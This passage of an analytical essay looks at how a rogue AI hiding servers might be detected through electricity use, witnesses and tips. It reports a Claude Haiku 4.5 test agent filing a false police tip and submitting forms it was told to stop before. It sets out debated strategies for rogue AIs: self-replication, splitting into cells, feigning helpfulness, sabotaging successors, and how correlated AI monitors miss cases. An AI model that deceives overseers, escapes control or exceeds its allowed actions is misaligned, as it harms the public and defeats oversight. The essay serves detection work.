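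In half of the foiled plots, police had to investigate a clue further before they had grounds for a full inquiry. In four of the 18 attacks, including those of 11 September 2001, officials had a clue beforehand but ignored it or failed to pass it on. Follow-up was also a problem in Reedley and Japan.

### False alarms and innocent people

Strom and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of 1.3 million emergency calls to police in Washington, DC, over 20 months. More than 40,000 of the calls reported a suspicious person or vehicle. The researchers classed fewer than 200 as potentially related to terrorism, mostly because someone was photographing or filming important infrastructure, and confirmed none of them. In most of these cases, the responding officer found nobody there.

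Police in Los Angeles had more success when officers did the flagging. In one year, officers ticked a box on about 1,374 crime reports that they thought might involve terrorism. The department credited the system with four terrorism-related arrests, or about one for every 340 flagged reports.

Officials who sort these reports have little chance to get better at it. None of the organisations that Strom and colleagues visited scored reports regularly against set criteria. Staff tended to pass on anything even slightly suspicious and rarely heard what became of it.

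A 2012 review by a US Senate subcommittee covered 13 months of reporting from fusion centres, which are regional offices that pool information from police and other agencies. The subcommittee could not identify a report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The Department of Homeland Security called the review out of date and misleading.

Mistaken reports can also harm the people they name. Khaled Ibrahim, an American whose job had included buying computers for his company, was the subject of a suspicious-activity report after he tried to buy in bulk at a shop in California. Someone buying equipment for a rogue AI might do the same, but so do thousands of ordinary employees. Ibrahim and four other men sued the Justice Department in 2014, arguing that its standard for such reports was too loose, and lost on appeal in 2019.

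Inspections also disturb innocent people. About a third of the British Columbia homes that officials inspected because of high electricity use had no cannabis-related safety violations, and the share of innocent people inspected in a search for rogue AI would probably be far larger.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a country has one million commercial sites that each draw a steady 100 kW, and rogue AIs run ten of them. Suppose also that local observers report half of the rogue sites and one in a thousand of the others.

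- Rogue sites reported: 10 × 50% = 5
- Other sites reported: 999,990 × 0.1% = about 1,000
- Share of reports that are correct: 5 ÷ 1,005 = about 0.5%, or one in 200

These observers are 500 times as likely to report a rogue site as an ordinary one, but ordinary sites are so much more common that 199 of every 200 reports are wrong. Less careful observers who flagged sites at the rate the Los Angeles police flagged their crime reports, about 1.2%, would make 12,000 false reports, and only one report in 2,400 would be correct.

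Suppose investigators check each reported site for a second sign, such as an employer nobody has met, and find it at half of the rogue sites. How much this helps them identify rogue sites depends on whether the two signs have a common cause.

| Evidence | Rogue sites remaining | Other sites remaining | Chance that a remaining site is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign only | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
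| Second sign unrelated to the first | 2.5 on average | 1 | 71% |
| Second sign often found with the first | 2.5 on average | 200 | 1.2% |

The middle row assumes that one in a thousand of the ordinary sites also shows the second sign, and the last row assumes one in five. Heat and high electricity use belong in the last row, because the same machines cause both and an ordinary web-hosting company would have them too. A technician who has already noticed the heat would therefore learn much more from hearing the tenant claim to be storing furniture than from seeing a high electricity bill.

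Waiting for a second sign also means missing more rogue sites. Five of the ten go unreported if people report after one sign, compared with an average of 7.5 if they wait for two.

A thousand false reports might still be manageable. An inspector who settled two a day would finish all 1,005 in about 500 working days, or a little over two years. The bigger problem is that an inspector may not be able to settle them at all, because a rogue AI's servers look like anyone else's.

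### A false tip from an AI

AI agents can also file false reports. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank, as an anonymous witness might.

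Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal.

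The Philadelphia tip never reached investigators because the system had marked it as spam. Officials have not explained why it was marked. If the missing contact details contributed, the filter could discard tips from witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

Anderson's (2026) *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* reports that police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the records of their unsolved murder website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the automated testing. The company notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

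One tip in a spam folder does little damage, but an AI could write many. In the worked example, another thousand plausible reports about ordinary sites would reduce the share of correct reports from one in 200 to one in 400. The AI could write them with very little effort, while an inspector settling two a day would need another 500 working days to check them.

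## Whether a capable AI would leave these traces

Most of the traces in these cases came from people, and the rest from AI agents that made little effort to hide. A more capable AI might behave differently, and people disagree about how. Some think it couldn't grow without being seen. Others think it could stay small or spread out until it was too strong to stop, or that it would never need to hide because people would give it what it wanted.

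### Growing without being seen

The view that growth exposes a rogue AI was discussed at length in an online exchange in 2024. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that AI systems able to copy themselves and earn enough to cover their running costs might soon be impossible to remove. If renting a graphics processor costs $1 an hour and an AI can earn $1 an hour with it, the AI can keep running indefinitely and spend any extra earnings on more copies. A single surviving copy could start the spread again.

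Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that he didn't find this very threatening. Such an AI would operate on the fringes of society while people tried to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If it spent millions of dollars on computing, it would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and the authorities have many ways to catch those. He thought a superintelligent AI, however, could manage all of this.

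The physical evidence supports Ngo's argument as long as the AI is trying to keep up with frontier models. Training one takes at least 10 MW, and an undisguised site becomes recognisable from outside at roughly that power. Residents noticed the turbines at xAI's 300 MW site in Memphis within weeks.

But an AI would have less need to grow if the companies slowed down, as Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in the same 2024 exchange. Ngo replied that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also restrict rogue AIs' access to computing. Greenblatt thought that would reduce the problem without removing it. His point matters more now that the head of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), has proposed that developers limit how fast they improve their models so that safety work can catch up.

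Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks AIs could overpower humanity by sheer numbers, even if they were no cleverer than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. He assumes that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ at full speed, so:

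- 100 H100s (a container, 100 kW) = 1,000 copies
- 10,000 H100s (10 MW) = 100,000 copies
- 30 million H100s (30,000 MW) = 300 million copies

The last of these is a hundred times the size of the Memphis site and would need more chips than Epoch AI has counted worldwide. No AI could hide a population of that size on today's chips, though this doesn't refute Karnofsky, who expects companies to run most of the copies openly. The container is more worrying, because a thousand tireless workers could do a lot. But Karnofsky assumes that each worker needs only a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in the report he drew on. With that estimate, the container would hold a hundred workers.

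### Staying small and spreading out

Karnofsky expects AIs that turned against people to want a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could rent or buy it for them. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to detect the danger. He suggests the operation could look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

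Hjalmar Wijk made a similar case in the 2024 exchange. He thought a rogue AI could get its chips through hired people and start-up companies, and run them in ordinary office buildings. If it split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, it might be as hard to eliminate as an insurgency or a network of hackers. He thought AIs of roughly human ability would be difficult to shut down completely, but he did not claim they could obtain even 5% of the world's graphics processors or take over.

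Greenblatt guessed that a leading model's weights might take up five terabytes. A cell running that model would need 8 to 12 servers with eight H100s each, or 64 to 96 chips, which would fit in the container. Wijk considered a model twice that size running on 20 servers, which would draw about 160 kW. Another commenter reported renting three such servers the week before without any identity check.

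John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, disagrees. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he calls it "completely unrealistic" to imagine today's best models popping up around the world, because they need massive data centres just to run. A company needs massive data centres to serve millions of customers, but that isn't the same as running one copy. Developers don't publish the size of their best models, so Greenblatt's guess could be too low, though it would have to be a hundred times too low for one copy to fill a 10 MW site.

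Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Hijacked household devices would be poorly suited to running the agents, since two million TV boxes do the work of about 40 H100s at most. But a botnet can do a great deal of damage without running any AI. The agents could run on a few good servers and use the hijacked devices only for attacks, and a neighbour would then have very little to notice before an attack.

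Splitting up also changes the odds of discovery. Suppose each site with 100 H100s has a 5% chance of being found in any year, independently of the others:

| Number of sites | Total H100s | Chance that somebody finds at least one in a year | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99.4% | 5 |

With 100 sites, somebody would almost certainly find something, as Ngo argues, but the discovery would barely set the AI back, as Wijk argues. The outcome depends on whether one site leads investigators to the rest. In Johor, one site led easily to the others because the same manager ran all four Bitcoin premises. Separate cells would need separate managers, suppliers and bank accounts, so more people would know something. But an inspector who closes one unit for dangerous wiring would have no reason to suspect that 99 others exist.

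### Being given everything openly

Karnofsky has also described a strategy that would leave no physical trace. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says that in many ways an AI's best plan would be to "do absolutely nothing". The AI would be helpful and honest, give nobody a reason to worry, and wait while people made it more powerful and put it in charge of more things.

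Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, expect people to be just as willing to help. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, suggests that companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots. An AI could also pay, trick or blackmail people, or just ask them for help. When OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back, even though that model hadn't been trying to recruit anyone.

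Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would be content with a digital existence. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans live above ground but still dig pit mines because metal is useful. They therefore agree that a powerful AI would eventually make itself visible. If people had already given it control of robots, though, seeing the mine would come too late to help. They also think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, which is a far smaller footprint than a data centre.

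The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back because success would attract too much attention. It runs on 200,000 graphics processors owned by its developer. If those were H100s, they would draw about 200 MW, and anyone driving past could see the building.

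Seeing a data centre from outside wouldn't tell local people much about what it is doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* argues that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues built could probably tell the two apart with a fast enough power meter, so this is a little too pessimistic. But the meter couldn't show whether the developer or the AI had decided what to train.

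Waiting has risks for the AI too. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that a patient AI might be replaced by a newer model that didn't share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could create a deadline, and thought the AI might respond by quietly interfering with the training of its successors. He also expects some AIs to act rashly. Either behaviour could reveal an AI to the developer's staff, but not to people living nearby.

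Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more sceptical about the handover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations are slow to adopt AI for important work and that a system would first have to prove reliable in less critical jobs. This requirement should screen out an AI that misbehaves carelessly. It offers less protection against the AI that Karnofsky describes, which would deliberately behave well in all of those jobs, but the delay would give people more time to examine it.

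### The ship that hid in plain sight

The CIA once built an enormous ship in public while keeping its purpose secret. In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific with nuclear missiles on board. The Soviet navy couldn't find it, but the United States did, about 5,000 metres down. The CIA wanted to raise it, but no existing ship could lift that much weight from that depth.

The CIA needed a ship nearly 190 metres long, with a tall derrick in the middle, and could not have hidden its construction. So the agency persuaded the billionaire Howard Hughes to lend his name to a cover story. His company announced that the ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, would mine manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed. A Pennsylvania shipyard launched it in November 1972.

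The story explained almost everything an observer could see. A mining ship would plausibly have heavy lifting gear and miles of pipe, and would stay in one place for weeks. Hughes was known for secrecy, so it seemed natural that he wouldn't let visitors look around. The giant claw that would grip the submarine was harder to explain, so Lockheed built it inside a covered barge in California. With the barge submerged, the crew loaded the claw into the ship from underneath.

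In the summer of 1974 the ship took up position over the wreck. Soviet vessels watched it from nearby for about two weeks without realising what it was doing. During the lift, part of the claw broke and most of the submarine fell back to the seabed. The crew recovered one section, which held the bodies of six sailors.

The secret came out because of a burglary. In June 1974 thieves broke into Hughes's offices in Los Angeles and stole documents, and the CIA feared that one of the documents described the project. More people learned about the project during the search for the papers, and reporters began to hear about it. The Los Angeles Times printed an incomplete story in February 1975. The CIA's director persuaded other editors to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson broke the news on the radio in March, and the agency gave up its plan to return for the rest of the submarine.

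Inspecting the ship more closely would probably not have helped, since even the Soviet navy failed to see through the story. Asking how much ore it sold would have been more useful, and a similar question about sales might expose a property company that has never completed a deal. But seabed mining was so new that nobody knew what a normal operation earned. Losses at an AI start-up would not look suspicious today either, because people are used to these companies buying a lot of equipment and losing money.

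A rogue AI would lack some of the CIA's other advantages, such as security-cleared contractors and the ability to ask newspaper editors to hold a story in the national interest. But many of the people on board had to know what they were lifting, while the technicians in an AI's data centre could do their jobs without knowing who the customer was.

### The operations nobody finds

We know about the *Glomar Explorer*'s secret mission largely because of an office burglary. Nearly all the evidence about hidden operations has a similar selection bias, because the cases available for study are mostly the ones that failed to stay hidden, and those may differ from the rest.

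Suppose there are 100 hidden operations. Eighty are careless, and the authorities find 80% of them. The other 20 are careful, and the authorities find 5% of those.

| | Found | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 64 | 16 |
| Careful | 1 | 19 |

More than half of the people whose operations are still hidden are careful, but anyone studying only the 65 known cases would conclude that such people almost always make careless mistakes. The rough estimate of six to fourteen months for a Malaysian Bitcoin mine has the same weakness, because it covers only mines that somebody found.

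Secrets that governments choose to reveal are less affected by this bias. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War, and the public didn't learn what they had achieved until the 1970s. So a large staff doesn't always mean an early leak. But those people had patriotic reasons and a strict secrecy law to keep them quiet, which strangers hired by a rogue AI would not have.

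Random inspections would avoid selection bias, but they would probably miss something very rare. If inspectors visited 1,000 randomly chosen sites and found no rogue AI, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about three sites in 1,000 had one. In a country with a million such sites, up to about 3,000 could still have one. The true number could also be zero, because selection bias makes the known cases an unreliable guide but isn't evidence that there are others.

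### Loyal copies and hired strangers

Human conspiracies often fail because somebody brags, wants a bigger share or makes a deal with the police. Copies of one AI might do none of these things. Amodei writes that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that around 1,200 agents were on a shared message board and that 700 of them went on to coordinate an attack.

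This is evidence that copies can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they would stay loyal under pressure, because nobody offered those agents anything to change sides. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. In what the article treats as a separate incident, OpenAI's agents were also indiscreet, using a public wiki as their message board. Cooperation between different companies' AIs may be harder, and Karnofsky thinks coordination could be one of their main obstacles.

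An AI's biggest disadvantage is that it can't do physical work itself. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI testing organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when that might change. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand itself without any human labour within ten years. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within twenty years.

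They also disagree about how many people an AI would need in the meantime. Cotra suggests that as few as a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, wearing head cameras and taking the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because even if a robot can do 99% of a job, somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and the jobs are scattered across the world. Both estimates are for a whole industrial economy. A hidden server room might need only one or two people, though Lee's point still holds there, because somebody has to be in the room when a pump fails. An AI could also split up the smaller errands so that most workers learned very little.

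The camera and earpiece also show how little an AI would know about a place. It would learn about its premises from cameras, sensors and what its workers chose to mention. It might not know that the unit smells of hot plastic, that everybody on the estate remembers when it was empty, or that the landlord's sister works for the electricity company. Lee calls this tacit knowledge. His example is the staff of Taiwan's chip factories, who know which settings keep a particular machine working, even though those settings aren't in any textbook.

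A human criminal can walk round the building and see what the neighbours see, but an AI would have to think of asking someone to look. Even with that advantage, the people running the laboratory in Reedley didn't deal with the hose in the wall, which they could have spotted at any time.

### What an independent check is worth

Even if local people are unreliable witnesses, they may be useful because they make different mistakes from the AI systems that watch other AIs. Suppose a developer uses three AI monitors, and each misses 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same case is:

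- 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

If the three monitors make identical errors, together they miss 10%, the same as one monitor alone. Real monitors' errors would probably overlap only partly. If 5% of cases fool all three for the same reason and their other errors are unrelated, they miss just over 5% together. Adding more monitors with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

Now add a human channel, meaning neighbours, technicians and hired workers, that independently catches 30% of cases. It misses the other 70%, so:

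| Errors of the three AI monitors | Missed by the monitors | Missed after adding the human channel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Half shared | 5% | 3.5% |
| Identical | 10% | 7% |

Out of 1,000 cases, the human channel would catch 30 that identical monitors missed, but on average less than one that unrelated monitors missed. The human channel is therefore most valuable when the monitors share a weakness, and their owner may not know that they share one.

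The 30% figure is generous. Complaints could have prompted at most 15% of TNB's mining cases, and those mines were stealing electricity. At 15%, human reports would reduce the miss rate of identical monitors from 10% to 8.5%.

Local people may also tend to miss the same cases as the monitors, because an AI careful enough to fool the monitors is probably careful about the buildings it uses. If the monitors missed 10% of cases, and local people caught 30% of all cases but only 10% of those the monitors missed, 9% would still go undetected. Local people would not help detect an AI that never left its developer's data centre.

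### How the independence can be lost

Witness reports stop being an independent check on the AI monitors if an AI decides which reports people read. An agency with millions of tips has an obvious reason to let AI sort them. If the sorting system shares the monitors' weakness, it may dismiss the reports that would have revealed what the monitors missed. In the example with identical monitors, losing half of those reports would raise the share missed from 7% to 8.5%, and losing all of them would raise it to 10%, the same as if the witnesses had seen nothing.

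The same thing can happen before anyone makes a report. A utility might use AI to read its meters and choose which customers a technician should visit. If the software treats a steady 100 kW as normal for a small technology company, it will nearly always be right, but no technician will visit the site where it is wrong.

A technician who does visit may ask an AI assistant why a furniture store needs so much cooling. The assistant might sensibly suggest that antiques need a steady temperature, and that could satisfy her. It could give this answer without working with the rogue AI. If the two ran on similar models, a cover story that the rogue AI found convincing enough to use might also convince the assistant. Investigators already depend on AI in this way. For example, Hugging Face's security team used a model to help analyse the July attack.

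In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that many businesses use AI under agreements that require the developer to delete every conversation, so an AI could cause a disaster and leave no record that it was responsible. A worker who remembered the AI's instructions might then be one of the few remaining sources of evidence, if someone was willing to listen.

As a safeguard, people could read a random sample of the tips that the software rejects. The FBI's online tip line received roughly 270,000 tips a year in the years with published figures. If software rejected nearly all of them, a 1% sample would be about 2,700 a year, or 11 every working day, which one employee could read. The sample would show how often the software was wrong, but any particular rejected tip would still have a 99% chance of going unread.
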